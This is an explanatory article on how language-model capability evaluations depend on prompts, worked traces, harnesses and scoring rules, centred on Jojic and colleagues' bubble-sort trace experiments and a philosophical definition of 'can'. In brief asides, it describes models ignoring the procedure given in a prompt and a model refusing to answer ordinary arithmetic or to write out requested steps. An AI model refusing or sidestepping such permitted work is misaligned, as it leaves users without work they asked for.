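# Evaluating language models that can run algorithms given in a prompt, and deciding what counts as the model's own capability

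## What a capability test measures

A capability evaluation tests what an AI model can do. For a language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, the test is usually a set of written problems, and the result is the share the model gets right. Evaluators want to use this result to judge the model's capability, meaning what it can do reliably under stated conditions, but a single test shows only what the model did on that occasion, with that wording.

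The difference matters most for problems that can be solved by an algorithm, a fixed procedure that anyone can carry out step by step. A model may fail such a problem when asked in plain language, then solve it when the prompt (the text given to the model) contains the procedure. The model may have had the ability all along, with the plain question failing to bring it out, or whoever wrote the prompt may have done the hard part.

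### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It takes in a sequence of tokens and computes a score for every token that could come next. The surrounding software uses the scores to pick one, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

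$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$

where $S_0$ is the user's input, $M$ is one run of the model, and $\oplus$ means adding to the end.

Each run can do only a limited amount of calculation, and only the token it adds carries over to the next run. Real systems also store some intermediate results to save time, but the model could recompute all of them from the tokens. Levy and colleagues compare this to a person in a room with a whiteboard who loses all memory every ten seconds and may add one word to the board each time. The person can still finish a long calculation, as long as the board always holds what they need for the next ten seconds.

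Text that a model has already written can serve as its working memory. A model that answers 3,847 × 926 directly, with no written intermediate steps, has to get the first digit right in the forward pass that produces it. If it writes down the partial products first, later passes can read them and add them.

Levy and colleagues warn against reading a model's written steps as an account of how it reached its answer. They compare the steps to the intermediate values in a program that computes the Catalan numbers, a sequence in which each number depends on all the earlier ones. The program needs 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to compute 42, but those numbers don't explain 42. *Understanding LLM Failures* (2026) points out that written steps can also be wrong, and that later runs of the model may not use them. An evaluator can test whether the steps affect the answer by altering one and seeing whether the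 answer changes.

Evaluators used to get a direct answer from many models by asking a short question. But developers now train models to write out a long "chain of thought" before they answer, whether or not the prompt asks for it. These "reasoning systems" became mainstream during 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by more than 100 experts. An evaluator who wants a direct answer now has to switch the reasoning off, where the developer allows it, and check that the model answered without it.

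### The parts of a test

Bubble sort puts a list in order by going through it from left to right, comparing each number with its right-hand neighbour and swapping the two if the left one is larger. It repeats this until a whole pass makes no swaps. In *GPT is becoming a Turing machine*, Jojic, Wang and Jojic (2023) asked a version of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to count the swaps. Models of that time could sort a list and recite the code for bubble sort, but counting the swaps is harder because the number can't be read off the sorted list. A leading model of 2026 should have no trouble with five numbers, but the problem is still a useful example because it is small enough to show every part of a test.

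The problem is the general task of counting the swaps for a given list. A query is one instance of the problem before anyone puts it into words, for example the list 0, 3, 8, 5, 6, for which the right answer is 2. The prompting strategy is the rule that turns a query into the text the model receives, and it is usually a template with a blank for the list. Here are the inputs that three strategies make from the same query.

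The bare question:

> What is the smallest number of swaps of neighbouring numbers that puts the list 0, 3, 8, 5, 6 in ascending order?

The question with the algorithm named:

> Use bubble sort to put the list 0, 3, 8, 5, 6 in ascending order. How many swaps does the algorithm make?

The question with a worked trace of another list:

> Problem: count the swaps that bubble sort makes on 3, 2, 1.
> Start. List: 3, 2, 1. Swaps: 0.
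> Pass 1. Is 3 larger than 2? Yes, so swap. List: 2, 3, 1. Swaps: 1.
> Is 3 larger than 1? Yes, so swap. List: 2, 1, 3. Swaps: 2.
> Pass 2. Is 2 larger than 1? Yes, so swap. List: 1, 2, 3. Swaps: 3.
> Is 2 larger than 3? No, so keep. List: 1, 2, 3. Swaps: 3.
> Pass 3. Is 1 larger than 2? No, so keep. List: 1, 2, 3. Swaps: 3.
> Is 2 larger than 3? No, so keep. List: 1, 2, 3. Swaps: 3.
> No swap in this pass, so stop. Answer: 3.
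>
> Problem: count the swaps that bubble sort makes on 0, 3, 8, 5, 6.
> Start.

A trace is a written record of each step of an algorithm and the state after that step. In this prompt, the trace serves as an execution procedure, which is any set of instructions or worked example that shows the model which steps to carry out.

The bare question needs the word "neighbouring". Bubble sort always makes the smallest possible number of neighbour swaps, so the bare question has the same answer as the other two inputs. Without that word, the answers can differ. For example, sorting 3, 2, 1 takes three swaps of neighbours, but only one if the 3 and the 1 may trade places directly. The model would then lose marks for correctly answering a different question. The example list also needs a different answer from the query. Jojic and colleagues used 2, 3, 1, 5 as their example, which takes two swaps, so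 a model could score a point on 0, 3, 8, 5, 6 by copying the example's answer. Copying would seldom have worked across the 100 lists in their test.

The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software around the model. It supplies the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's text), offers tools, manages memory and decides when to stop. The harness for counting swaps can be minimal. But if it includes a tool that runs code, the model can write a ten-line program and report the output, in which case an ordinary computer did the counting. On long tasks, a poorly fitted harness can greatly lower a score. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison in which one harness scored 19.1% with a minimal connection to the benchmark (the standard set of tasks) and 73.4% with a full connection.

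The scoring rule defines what counts as success. For a swap count, the rule must specify whether "two" counts as "2" and whether a right number at the end of a faulty trace is marked correct. How the rule treats repeated attempts affects the score much more. A model that gets a query right three times in ten has an average score of 30% on that query. If the rule instead counts the query as solved when any of ten independent attempts succeeds, the model's chance of solving it is 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97%.

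The last element is the guessing baseline, the score a test-taker would get by always giving the most common correct answer. A list of five different numbers takes between 0 and 10 swaps to sort, so picking one of the eleven possible answers at random is right about 9% of the time. Always answering "5" scores about 18% on average, because 22 of the 120 possible orders take exactly five swaps, more than take any other number. In the 100 lists that Jojic and colleagues drew, the most common answer was right 23% of the time. They preferred this baseline to random guessing because a model given several solved examples in its prompt may repeat the answer that appears most often in them. Their best result without a worked trace was 27%, and with only 100 lists, a four-point lead over the baseline is well within chance.

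### What a failure shows, and whose success it is

When a model gets the bare question wrong, what the evaluator learns depends on the several ways the model could have reached a right answer.

A model can solve a task by recall, which means producing an answer or an algorithm that was stored during training. A model that writes out the standard code for bubble sort on request is probably recalling it, since the code is all over the internet. A model can also use composition, which means combining known facts or operations into a solution that the prompt does not give. For example, to find how many swaps bubble sort makes, a model can combine two facts: each swap of neighbours removes exactly one out-of-order pair, and a sorted list has none left. It can then count the out-of-order pairs instead of sorting the list. If the only such pairs are 8 before 5 and 8 before 6, the answer is 2. A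 third way is simulated execution, which means carrying out the algorithm's steps in generated text without an external computer. Here the model would write down the list and the running count of swaps after every comparison.

A wrong answer to the bare question doesn't show why the model failed. The model may lack the algorithm, or it may have the algorithm but not apply it to a question that doesn't explicitly mention sorting. It may also start correctly and lose count on the fourth comparison.

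Elicitation is any effort to get a model's best performance, whether through prompts, repeated attempts, tools, harnesses or further training. For example, an evaluator might notice that a model answers a question with only a number, add "write down the list after every comparison" to the prompt, and find that the score rises. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score on a simple test and its score with more elicitation.

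Now suppose the model answers 2 when the prompt contains the worked trace. That success required both the prompt writer and the model. The prompt writer picked the algorithm, decided what to write down at each step and showed when to stop. The model applied the pattern to a longer list with different numbers, made the comparisons and kept the count. Jojic and colleagues raised their model's score from 27% to 100% with their best worked trace. They suspected that some hard benchmark tasks were a better test of the people writing the prompts than of the models.

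### Who needs to know

A prompt or harness can favour one of the models being compared. If model A answers the bare question and model B does not, B may be the weaker model, or it may need different wording. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scores 45.9% on SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, in a standardised harness and 55.4% in Anthropic's own Claude Code. A gap that large could easily reverse a ranking, though in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) three models kept the same order in all three harness settings. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) found that how well rankings agree between harnesses depends heavily on the benchmark, with agreement ranging from 0.15 on one set of web-browsing tasks to 0.85 on a benchmark about reproducing research results. A researcher who has tried only one harness can't tell whether another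 would change the ranking.

A developer or regulator judging danger usually has to test for the most a model can do, because a determined user can try many prompts. A failure after little effort, such as on one bare question about making a weapon, is weak evidence that the model is safe. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that several developers have released recent models with extra safeguards because they could not confidently rule out that the models would help novices develop weapons. The evaluator also has to consider how much the prompt contributed. If the model succeeds only when the prompt spells out every step, whoever wrote the prompt already had the dangerous knowledge, and the model may have added little beyond carrying out the steps. It is much more worrying if the model supplies missing steps itself.

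Someone choosing a product often doesn't need to decide whether the model or its harness deserves the credit for a result, because the two come together. They need to know whether the product works with the kind of request they will actually type. A high score that depended on a carefully worked trace in the prompt is of little use to someone who will only ask the bare question, unless the product adds the trace behind the scenes. NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from an international network of nine countries and the European Union, advises evaluators to keep test conditions close to real use when they want to predict real use. Users also need to consider cost. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that the same model's success rate differed by at most 8 percentage points between harnesses, while the number of tokens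 used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40.

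## How a prompt gets a model to run an algorithm

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a kind of neural network that passes text through a fixed stack of layers. Each layer updates a set of numbers for every token, using the previous layer's numbers for that token and the tokens before it. The last layer produces a score for each possible next token. A model with 40 layers does 40 rounds of this work for each token it writes, however hard the question is. If an answer takes more rounds than that, the model has to write out intermediate steps.

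### What fits into a single pass

A long calculation isn't necessarily hard for a transformer. To count the sevens in a list, a thousand people could each look at one number and raise a hand if it is a seven. A longer list would need more people but hardly any more time. A transformer layer suits this kind of job because it works on all the tokens at once. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) treats a forward pass (one run of the model) as a "shallow circuit", a network of simple operations whose depth stays the same however long the input is. Counting takes only one layer of such a circuit.

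Following an object through a series of rotations is different, because each new orientation depends on the one before. He and colleagues trained small transformers on a mathematical version of this problem with 60 possible orientations, so a random guess is right 1.7% of the time. Models that wrote down the orientation after every rotation got every sequence right, up to the longest at 128 rotations. When the researchers replaced those written steps with filler, accuracy fell to between 1.5% and 1.9%. Other models learned to answer without writing anything down first, and could follow about 8 rotations with two layers, about 30 with four, and about 110 with eight. Models that wrote down only some of the orientations did no better than guessing on these sequences.

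In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) proved a limit of this kind for evaluating arithmetic expressions and solving systems of linear equations. A transformer with a fixed number of layers can't directly answer problems beyond a certain size, unless the network grows faster than any polynomial in the size of the problem. The proof assumes that shallow circuits of this type are strictly weaker than slightly deeper ones, which is widely believed but unproven. They also showed how to build a five-layer transformer that evaluates arithmetic expressions of any length, as long as it writes out each intermediate line. Each line goes back in as input, so the effective depth grows with the length of the text.

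How much a model gains depends on how many steps it may write. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked this out for different growth rates:

| Written steps, for an input of length n | What a transformer can compute |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems that a shallow circuit can solve |
| About log n | Slightly more at best |
| About n | Anything a finite-state machine can do (a device that reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps track of one of a fixed number of states) |
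| Any polynomial in n, such as n² or n³ | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last two rows assume a slightly idealised transformer, and "can" means only that some setting of the weights would work, though training may never find it. The limits in the first two rows hold for every transformer, but they matter only when the input is too long for the network's number of layers.

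That matters for the swap-counting problem, where the answer is also the number of out-of-order pairs. A list of five numbers has ten pairs, and a network could check them all at once and add up the results, which takes few layers. So the depth limit didn't force GPT-3 to fail the bare question. The same goes for some failures of newer models. He and colleagues gave the rotation problem in words to open-weight Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), with a table in the prompt showing what each rotation does. Without written steps, none got more than 3% right, even with only four rotations. An eight-layer toy model could follow about 110 rotations, so depth alone doesn't explain this well. More likely, the models had never learned to do this job in one pass. Each step only required looking up one entry in a table, which was probably close to things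 they had learned. Even with its full written reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter model got only 62% right with four rotations and 29% with eight.

In *To CoT or not to CoT?*, Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2025) combined results from over 100 papers and found that, on ordinary benchmarks, written steps produce large gains mainly in mathematics and logic. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) measured gains of 54 to 68 percentage points on two sets of maths problems, and between 0 and 4.6 points on two sets of multiple-choice questions about general knowledge and science. Kurtulush points out that the multiple-choice scores may be high because the models had seen the questions during training. The small gains therefore don't show that those questions need only shallow computation.

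### From scratchpads to algorithms in the prompt

The idea of using the output as working space goes back to *Show Your Work* (Nye, Andreassen and colleagues, 2021). They blamed the fixed number of layers for the poor arithmetic of models at the time, and proposed changing the task rather than the network by training models to write the steps of a calculation in a "scratchpad" before the answer. For 29 + 57, the model would write that 9 + 7 gives 6 with a carry of 1, then that 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, and then 86. The models trained on problems with up to eight digits. On sums with nine or ten digits, models without a scratchpad failed completely, while those with one improved with size.

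Nye and colleagues also asked a 137-billion-parameter model to predict what short Python programs would output. The scratchpad here was a trace that alternated between the next line of code to run and the value of every variable after it ran. With three examples in the prompt and no extra training, using the trace raised accuracy from 11% to 26.5%. The higher figure depended on a change to the scoring rule. The original rule required a variable named "output", but the model kept calling its result "v0", so the traces scored roughly zero.

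In 2022 Wei and colleagues introduced "chain-of-thought prompting", in which the prompt contains a few problems with solutions worked out step by step, and the model imitates the format without further training. Kojima and colleagues soon found that the phrase "Let's think step by step" could achieve much of the same effect without examples.

A worked solution can still leave the method unclear. Suppose the prompt shows 182 + 376, where 8 + 7 produces a carry and 2 + 6 doesn't. A reader who already knows addition sees the rule, but the example also fits the rule that the middle column always carries. *Teaching Algorithmic Reasoning via In-context Learning* (Zhou, Nova and colleagues, 2022) tried to remove this ambiguity by spelling out every operation, which it called algorithmic prompting. Its prompt for addition gave the reason for each carry. It also copied the remaining digits into every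 step, so that the model could always take the last digit instead of having to find, for example, the fourth from the right. With three worked sums of at most five digits in the prompt, OpenAI's Codex model code-davinci-002 could add numbers with answers of up to 19 digits almost perfectly.

Codex had certainly seen addition before, so the prompt might only have triggered a method it had already learned. To test this, Zhou and colleagues put errors into the prompt's worked sums. Accuracy fell slightly when a minority of the steps contained an error, and to nearly 0% when all of them did. If the model had taken only the format from the examples and then added in its usual way, the errors should have had little effect. They may just have confused the model, and a better test would compare its wrong answers with the ones the faulty procedure produces. But whenever the model got a sum right with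 the correct prompt, all its intermediate steps were right too, which is consistent with it carrying out the steps it had been shown.

### A trace that can run by itself

Jojic and colleagues used the same Codex model, a member of the GPT-3 family, to run algorithms with loops. Addition ends when the digits run out, but the number of passes bubble sort needs depends on the list and isn't known in advance. A prompt for bubble sort has to get the model to repeat a block of steps and stop at the right time.

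They called their method "iteration by regimenting self-attention". Self-attention is the mechanism by which a transformer weighs up the earlier tokens when it computes the next one. The idea was to make the trace so rigid and repetitive that the next line depends almost entirely on the right earlier lines. This is the course of the trace that the model has to write for the list 0, 3, 8, 5, 6:

| Pass | Comparison | True? | Action | List afterwards | Swaps so far | Any swap in this pass? |
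|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 < 3 | yes | keep | 0 3 8 5 6 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 3 < 8 | yes | keep | 0 3 8 5 6 | 0 | no |
| 1 | 8 < 5 | no | swap | 0 3 5 8 6 | 1 | yes |
| 1 | 8 < 6 | no | swap | 0 3 5 6 8 | 2 | yes |
| 2 | 0 < 3 | yes | keep | 0 3 5 6 8 | 2 | no |
| 2 | 3 < 5 | yes | keep | 0 3 5 6 8 | 2 | no |
| 2 | 5 < 6 | yes | keep | 0 3 5 6 8 | 2 | no |
| 2 | 6 < 8 | yes | keep | 0 3 5 6 8 | 2 | no |

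The last column determines when the model stops, and it resets to "no" at the start of each pass. If it is "yes" at the end of a pass, the model starts another; if it is still "no", the list is in order and the model gives the answer, 2. The worked example in the prompt, 2, 3, 1, 5, takes three passes of three comparisons, while the new list takes two passes of four. A model that copied the number of passes and comparisons from the example would therefore get the new list wrong. Across the test lists, the correct number of passes ranged from two to five.

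The order of words within a step also matters. The prompt always gives the reason before the action, as in "because 8 < 5 is false, we swap". If it were written as "we swap, because 8 < 5 is false", the model would have to choose "swap" before writing the result of the comparison. With the reason first, the hard part of each line is comparing two numbers, and the rest follows from the text already written.

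Each line also repeats the whole state, meaning everything the next step depends on. Jojic and colleagues tested two versions of the trace with the same example list. The model got 74% of the answers right with the first version, which recorded the list, the number of swaps and whether the current pass had included a swap. It got 100% right with the second, which added the current position in the list and the position where a pass ends. Without the position, the model has to work out from earlier lines which pair comes next. The prompts also differed in wording, so the missing position may not explain the whole gap.

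### Fragments, and keeping only the latest state

If each line contains the full state, the prompt doesn't need a complete example. Bubble sort with a swap counter has six kinds of step. At the end of a pass, the model either starts another or stops. Within a pass, the comparison is true or false, and an earlier swap in the same pass may or may not have happened, which makes four combinations. Jojic and colleagues wrote a prompt that began sorting 2, 3, 1, 5 and broke off mid-sentence, then showed one isolated step of each kind, each from a different made-up problem. The isolated steps didn't have to belong to a sensible run. One of them gives 6, 7, 3, 5 as the final list, which is out of order, but it illustrates the stopping rule correctly because the rule depends only on whether a swap took place.

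Prompts built from 7, 13, 19 or 25 such fragments averaged between 97% and 99% accuracy. None of these prompts showed a list worked through from start to finish, so the model had to join single steps into a full run rather than adapt a complete solution. In another test, Jojic and colleagues replaced ten steps of a worked example for checking parentheses with an ellipsis, and accuracy dropped from 96% to 91%.

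A full state also makes most of the earlier text unnecessary. After the fourth comparison in the table above, the model needs only one line: the list 0 3 5 6 8, two swaps, a swap in this pass, end of the pass. Jojic and colleagues wrote software that stopped the model whenever it completed a state, deleted all the text after the prompt except that state, and ran the model again. They called this skip-to-state. It saved space, which mattered a great deal when models could handle only a few thousand tokens, and it kept old lines from influencing new ones. The fragment scores come from runs with this software. With the complete worked example, deleting the old text lowered the score from 100% to 95%.

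Skip-to-state moves part of the work to the harness. The model still computes every step, but ordinary code selects the model's input.

### The scores

Jojic and colleagues tested the method on several textbook algorithms and one kind of logic puzzle. The table compares its percentage of right answers with the guessing baseline and the best result from ordinary prompts, some of which contained solved examples or the algorithm's code.

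| Task | Guessing baseline | Best ordinary prompt | With a trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swaps in bubble sort | 23 | 27 | 74 or 100, depending on the prompt |
| Longest stretch of a string with no repeated letter | 59 | 60 | 100 |
| Logical deduction puzzles | 20 | 32 | 76 |
| Whether parentheses match up | 50 | 56 | 96 |
| Longest common subsequence, short strings | 44 | 11 | 93 |
| Longest common subsequence, long strings | 10 | 16 | 28 |

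The longest common subsequence of two strings is the longest series of letters that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. For "bccba" and "ccaa" it is "cca", so the answer is 3. On the short strings, ordinary prompts did much worse than always guessing the same number would have. On the long strings, the model hit its token limit before finishing most problems, even with skip-to-state, so the 28% is a poor measure of how well it carried out the steps.

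The test sets for bubble sort and for repeated letters had only 100 items each. That is enough to distinguish 100% from 27%, but a model with a true success rate of 97% would still get a perfect score about one time in twenty. The prompts also took a lot of manual work, and the 100% score came from the best of several careful attempts. Jojic and colleagues advise using the same variable order, keywords, punctuation and spacing throughout a prompt, and they report that accuracy varied dramatically between prompts that used the same worked example.

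For the logic puzzles, the algorithm itself was faulty. The model had to find the order of five objects from clues such as "the robin is to the left of the finch". The prompt's procedure gives each object a number, goes through the clues one by one, and swaps two numbers whenever a clue is false. It stops after a round without swaps, but on some puzzles it never stops. For example, suppose there are three objects x, y and z, with the clues "x is smaller than y" and "y is the middle one", and the procedure starts from x = 2, y = 3, z = 1, as in the prompt's own example. The first clue is true. The second is false, so the procedure swaps the numbers of x and y, giving x = 3 and y = 2. In the next round the first clue is false, so it swaps them back, which makes the second clue false again. The procedure repeats these two swaps forever, although the puzzle has a solution, x = 1, y = 2, z = 3.

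When a run got stuck like this, Jojic and colleagues took the answer after the fourth round. Even a model that followed the procedure perfectly would have missed some of the puzzles, so the 76% reflects both the model's mistakes and the procedure's. Running the procedure as an ordinary program on the same puzzles would separate the two kinds of mistake.

GPT-4 came out while the work was being finished, so it was also tested on the short subsequence problems. When asked to write the standard program and execute it, GPT-4 got 49% right, barely above the guessing baseline of 44%. When asked to write out the intermediate steps too, it got 69%. An older, weaker model had scored higher with a better prompt, but GPT-4 was given neither the detailed trace nor the skip-to-state software. The comparison therefore shows how much those two helped, but not how well GPT-4 could have done with them.

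GPT-4 also filled in the steps unreliably. For "bccba" and "ccaa", the program builds a table of answers for longer and longer prefixes of the two strings, but GPT-4 showed only the empty table and the finished one. The last cell of the finished table has the right answer, 3, but another cell wrongly gives "b" and "ccaa" one letter in common. Scoring only the final number would count this run as a success.

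### What they concluded about evaluation

Tests of the time usually posed a problem in plain language, perhaps with a few solved examples, and treated the score as a measure of the model's ability. Jojic and colleagues objected that a trace is also a prompt, and one that contains at most one solved example. If a test's rules allow such prompts, then the 27% score on swap counting reflects the prompts people had tried, and plain-language tests vastly underestimate what models can do. Comparisons between models also become doubtful, because the model that fails may only lack the right prompt. They thought better prompts might get their Codex model to 100% on every task in the study, so they suspected that some hard benchmarks measured the prompt writers' skill.

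The textbook algorithms support this argument well. Codex could write the code for them, and Jojic and colleagues based the code in their comparison prompts on code it had written. Yet with that code in the prompt, the model did no better at counting swaps than it would have by always giving the most common answer. So it had the algorithm, and the trace later showed that it could perform the steps, but a plain-language question elicited neither. The trace added a layout for the work, a small addition compared with the rise in accuracy from 27% to 100%.

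The logic puzzles support it less well. Codex didn't know the swapping procedure, which Jojic and colleagues had devised. The benchmark was meant to test whether a model could work out the order from the clues, and putting the procedure in the prompt solved a large part of that problem. Calling the 32% an underestimate assumes that finding a method wasn't part of the ability being tested.

Prompts can also hurt, sometimes in ways the prompt writer wouldn't notice. Many lines in a trace look alike, and a model that continues text by following patterns can follow the wrong pattern. Jojic and colleagues gave Codex a series of true statements such as "2 < 6 is true" and "2 < 9 is true", followed by "Because 2 < 1 is", and measured how likely it was to continue with "true" or "false". After a few statements, it overwhelmingly preferred "false", the correct word. After seven, the odds were about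 even, and after more than seven, it usually preferred "true". Between one statement and fifteen, the odds of the wrong word rose more than a millionfold.

Every statement in the series was correct, so checking the earlier steps would not have caught the problem. An actual trace easily produces such a series. For example, the second pass over 0, 3, 8, 5, 6 consists of four true comparisons in a row, and a long, nearly sorted list would produce many more. Deleting all but the latest state removes the pattern, and this was one reason for using skip-to-state. *Code Simulation as a Proxy for High-order Tasks in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a related weakness in GPT-4.

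In that study, the model ran bubble sort on a list that contained the number 58 four times, and the correct next step differed from the text the model was most likely to produce.

Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to algorithms. In *Prompting Science Report 1*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) found that small changes in the prompt or the scoring could give very different results for the same model.

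### Once models write their own steps

Jojic and colleagues had to supply a trace because Codex didn't produce a usable one by itself. Reasoning models produce their own traces, and they learn to do this mostly from rewards. The Chinese company DeepSeek described one way to train them in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). An experimental model, R1-Zero, started as an ordinary language model and went through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and the training process strengthens whatever led to success. The rewards depended on whether the answer was right and in the required format. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) reports that during training the model's responses grew longer, its scores rose, and it began to go back over earlier steps with phrases like "wait". R1-Zero's text was hard to follow and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added thousands of examples of readable reasoning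 when training the final R1 model.

*Prompting Science Report 2* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) found that giving reasoning models a general instruction to think step by step brought only marginal gains and took 20% to 80% more time.

Worked examples can also lower a model's score. *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested three small models from 2024 on school maths problems. Mathstral, which its developer had trained for mathematical reasoning, got 83.8% right with only the question and at most 74.2% with human-written examples in the prompt. Llama-3.1-8B, a general-purpose model, improved with examples, from 67.3% to as much as 80.3%. Pushkin and colleagues think that the examples distract a model that already has its own way of laying out a solution, and they warn that the standard practice of testing with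 such examples makes reasoning models look weaker than they are. Jojic and colleagues made the opposite complaint, that testing with a plain question hides what a model can do.

Such differences come partly from the scoring. With one worked example, a third model in the study, Qwen2.5-7B, scored 3.0% when a program searched its output for an answer in a fixed format, and 86.9% when the researchers asked it to state its final answer separately. *AlgoPilot* reported a similar effect in 2026.

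In that work, a prompt that invited models to think about which algorithm to use seemed to lower their accuracy. The prompt also explained how to format code, and many models responded with a program instead of the answer the scoring software expected. Among the runs without a program, accuracy was about the same with both prompts, at 84% to 87%.

These results concern worked examples and general advice. A specific procedure can still help considerably, at least for smaller models. *PRIME* (2026) tested a long prompt with and without an instruction to check every candidate position systematically. Removing the instruction lowered accuracy by 24.9 percentage points for a model with 8 billion parameters, 15.7 points for one with 30 billion and 8.1 points for one with 120 billion. If the trend continues, the strongest current models would gain little from that instruction, but three models are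 weak evidence for a trend.

When a task has no fixed algorithm, a list of steps may improve how the reasoning looks more than it improves the result. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), nine models had to plan experiments that would distinguish between rival explanations. Explicit four-step instructions raised all nine models' scores for their predictions, one aspect of the written reasoning. The change in how often they identified the right explanation ranged from a 5.5-point drop to a 4.5-point gain, and each of the nine results was compatible with no change. However, the uncertainty was large enough to hide a modest benefit or harm.

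Having the whole procedure doesn't guarantee that a model will carry it out correctly, either. In *When LLMs Stop Following Steps*, Panda, Kadasi and colleagues (2026) gave 15 models complete instructions for a chain of simple sums, and average accuracy fell from 63% with 5 steps to 20% with 95. *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had also reported that models had trouble executing the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi puzzle when it was in the prompt.

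A reasoning model may also ignore the procedure in the prompt. *AlgBench* (2026) has a category for such errors, in which a model tries every possibility instead of using the efficient method the prompt asks for, derives the answer from a formula, or refuses to write out the steps. An evaluator could be fairly sure that Codex used the trace to get a correct swap count, because without the trace it scored no better than guessing. But a reasoning model that is given the worked trace and answers 2 for the list 0, 3, 8, 5, 6 may have sorted the list as shown or just counted the two pairs that are out of order.

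## What it means to say that a model can do something

Two evaluators may agree that a model correctly counts the swaps in bubble sort only when the prompt contains a worked trace, but disagree about whether the model can count swaps. They are testing different claims, so an evaluator has to decide what "can" means before running the test.

Philosophers have analysed "can" and "is able to" for over a century, mostly with people in mind. Harding and Sharadin (2024), in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, adapted that work to machine learning. They think that most people who build and test models rely on a definition like this one:

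> A model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does X.

The background conditions include the prompting strategy, how the software splits text into tokens, and the rule for picking the next token from the model's scores. The word "some" allows for abilities that a bare question does not bring out.

### Reliability, competence and coincidence

Harding and Sharadin set three requirements for a definition of capability, and the common view meets only two of them.

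To count as able to do a task, a model has to succeed at it reliably. A program that ignores its input and picks every token at random has a tiny chance of producing any answer that a language model could produce, so a single success shows very little. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sets two thresholds for a model's chance of solving a task. Below the lower one, success is practically impossible, and above the upper one, it is reliable. Between them, a right answer may be a lucky guess. Harding and Sharadin don't set a required level of reliability, because it depends on the capability. For example, an evaluator may worry about a model that produces hate speech in even one situation.

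The definition also has to separate competence from performance, a distinction that cognitive scientists take from the linguist Noam Chomsky. Competence is the underlying ability, and performance is what happens on a particular occasion. An expert who can tell Ming vases from forgeries may get one wrong in bad light without losing the ability. Similarly, a model's score can change with the prompt while the model stays the same. The common view allows for this, since failure under some conditions doesn't rule out success under others.

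The common view can't account for coincidence. Someone who has memorised which vases in a collection are forgeries will label all of them correctly without being able to detect a new forgery. Harding and Sharadin give two examples with addition. In one, the prompt is "Whatever I ask, output 57. What is 23 + 34?" and the model answers 57. In the other, the prompt asks for a random number between 50 and 60 whatever the question, and the model happens to answer 57. Neither correct answer is evidence that the model can add.

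Real tests have had the same problem. The language model BERT scored well on standard tests of whether one sentence follows from another, largely by using shortcuts such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premise. A model using that shortcut would accept that "the judge thanked the lawyer" follows from "the lawyer thanked the judge". When researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave wrong answers, BERT's performance dropped. GPT-4 had largely memorised a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so a high score on that set was weak evidence of causal reasoning.

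### The conditional analysis

To deal with coincidence, Harding and Sharadin add a condition to the common view. An old analysis of human ability holds that a person can do something if they would do it if they tried. Their version for models is:

A model M can do X if and only if, under some set of background conditions, M reliably succeeds at X across the queries for X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output.

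They call this "trying" for short, without implying that a model has intentions. They also propose a behavioural test for it. An output counts as aimed at X if and only if it meets two conditions:

- The model gives a different output after changes to the input that are relevant to X.
- The model gives the same output after changes to the input that are irrelevant to X.

A relevant change alters the query, while an irrelevant one alters only the wording around it. For "What is 23 + 34?", replacing 23 with 24 is relevant, and rewording the question to ask for "the sum of 23 and 34" is irrelevant. A model that is adding should change its answer after a relevant change and keep it after an irrelevant one. The model told to output 57 fails the first condition because it will still answer 57 when the sum is 24 + 34. The model told to pick a random number fails the second because it will probably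 give a new answer when "plus" replaces the plus sign. It could repeat 57 by luck, about one time in eleven if every number is equally likely, so an evaluator needs several rewordings.

A model can be trying to add even if its answers are wrong. For example, a model that never carries would answer 51 to 23 + 38 and 52 to 24 + 38, however the question is worded.

The test needs some care when different queries share an answer. Changing the list 0, 3, 8, 5, 6 to 1, 3, 8, 5, 6 leaves the number of swaps at 2, so a model that counts correctly would give the same output and seem to fail. The evaluator should pick changes that alter the right answer, such as changing the list to 0, 3, 5, 8, 6, which takes one swap.

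Harding and Sharadin turn the analysis into a protocol:

1. Fix what counts as a query and what counts as success, and generate many queries.
2. Choose several sets of background conditions, and carry out steps 3 and 4 for each set.
3. Turn every query into an input and run it through the model.
4. Check whether each output is aimed at X, using a test registered in advance, and throw away the outputs that aren't.
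5. If there is a set of conditions in which the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries, it can do X. If there is no such set, it can't.

Suppose a model refuses to answer 50 of 200 addition questions and gets 147 of the other 150 right. It scores 73.5% on all the questions, but 98% on the ones it tried. With another prompt, it might refuse 196 questions and get the other four right. That is a perfect score on the questions it tried, but a model that is right only half the time would get four out of four one time in 16. Harding and Sharadin therefore warn against claims that rest on a narrow range of queries.

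The negative verdict in step 5 is harder to justify than the positive one. An evaluator can try only a few of the sets of conditions that the definition covers. If all of those fail, the evaluator has learned only that those prompts didn't work.

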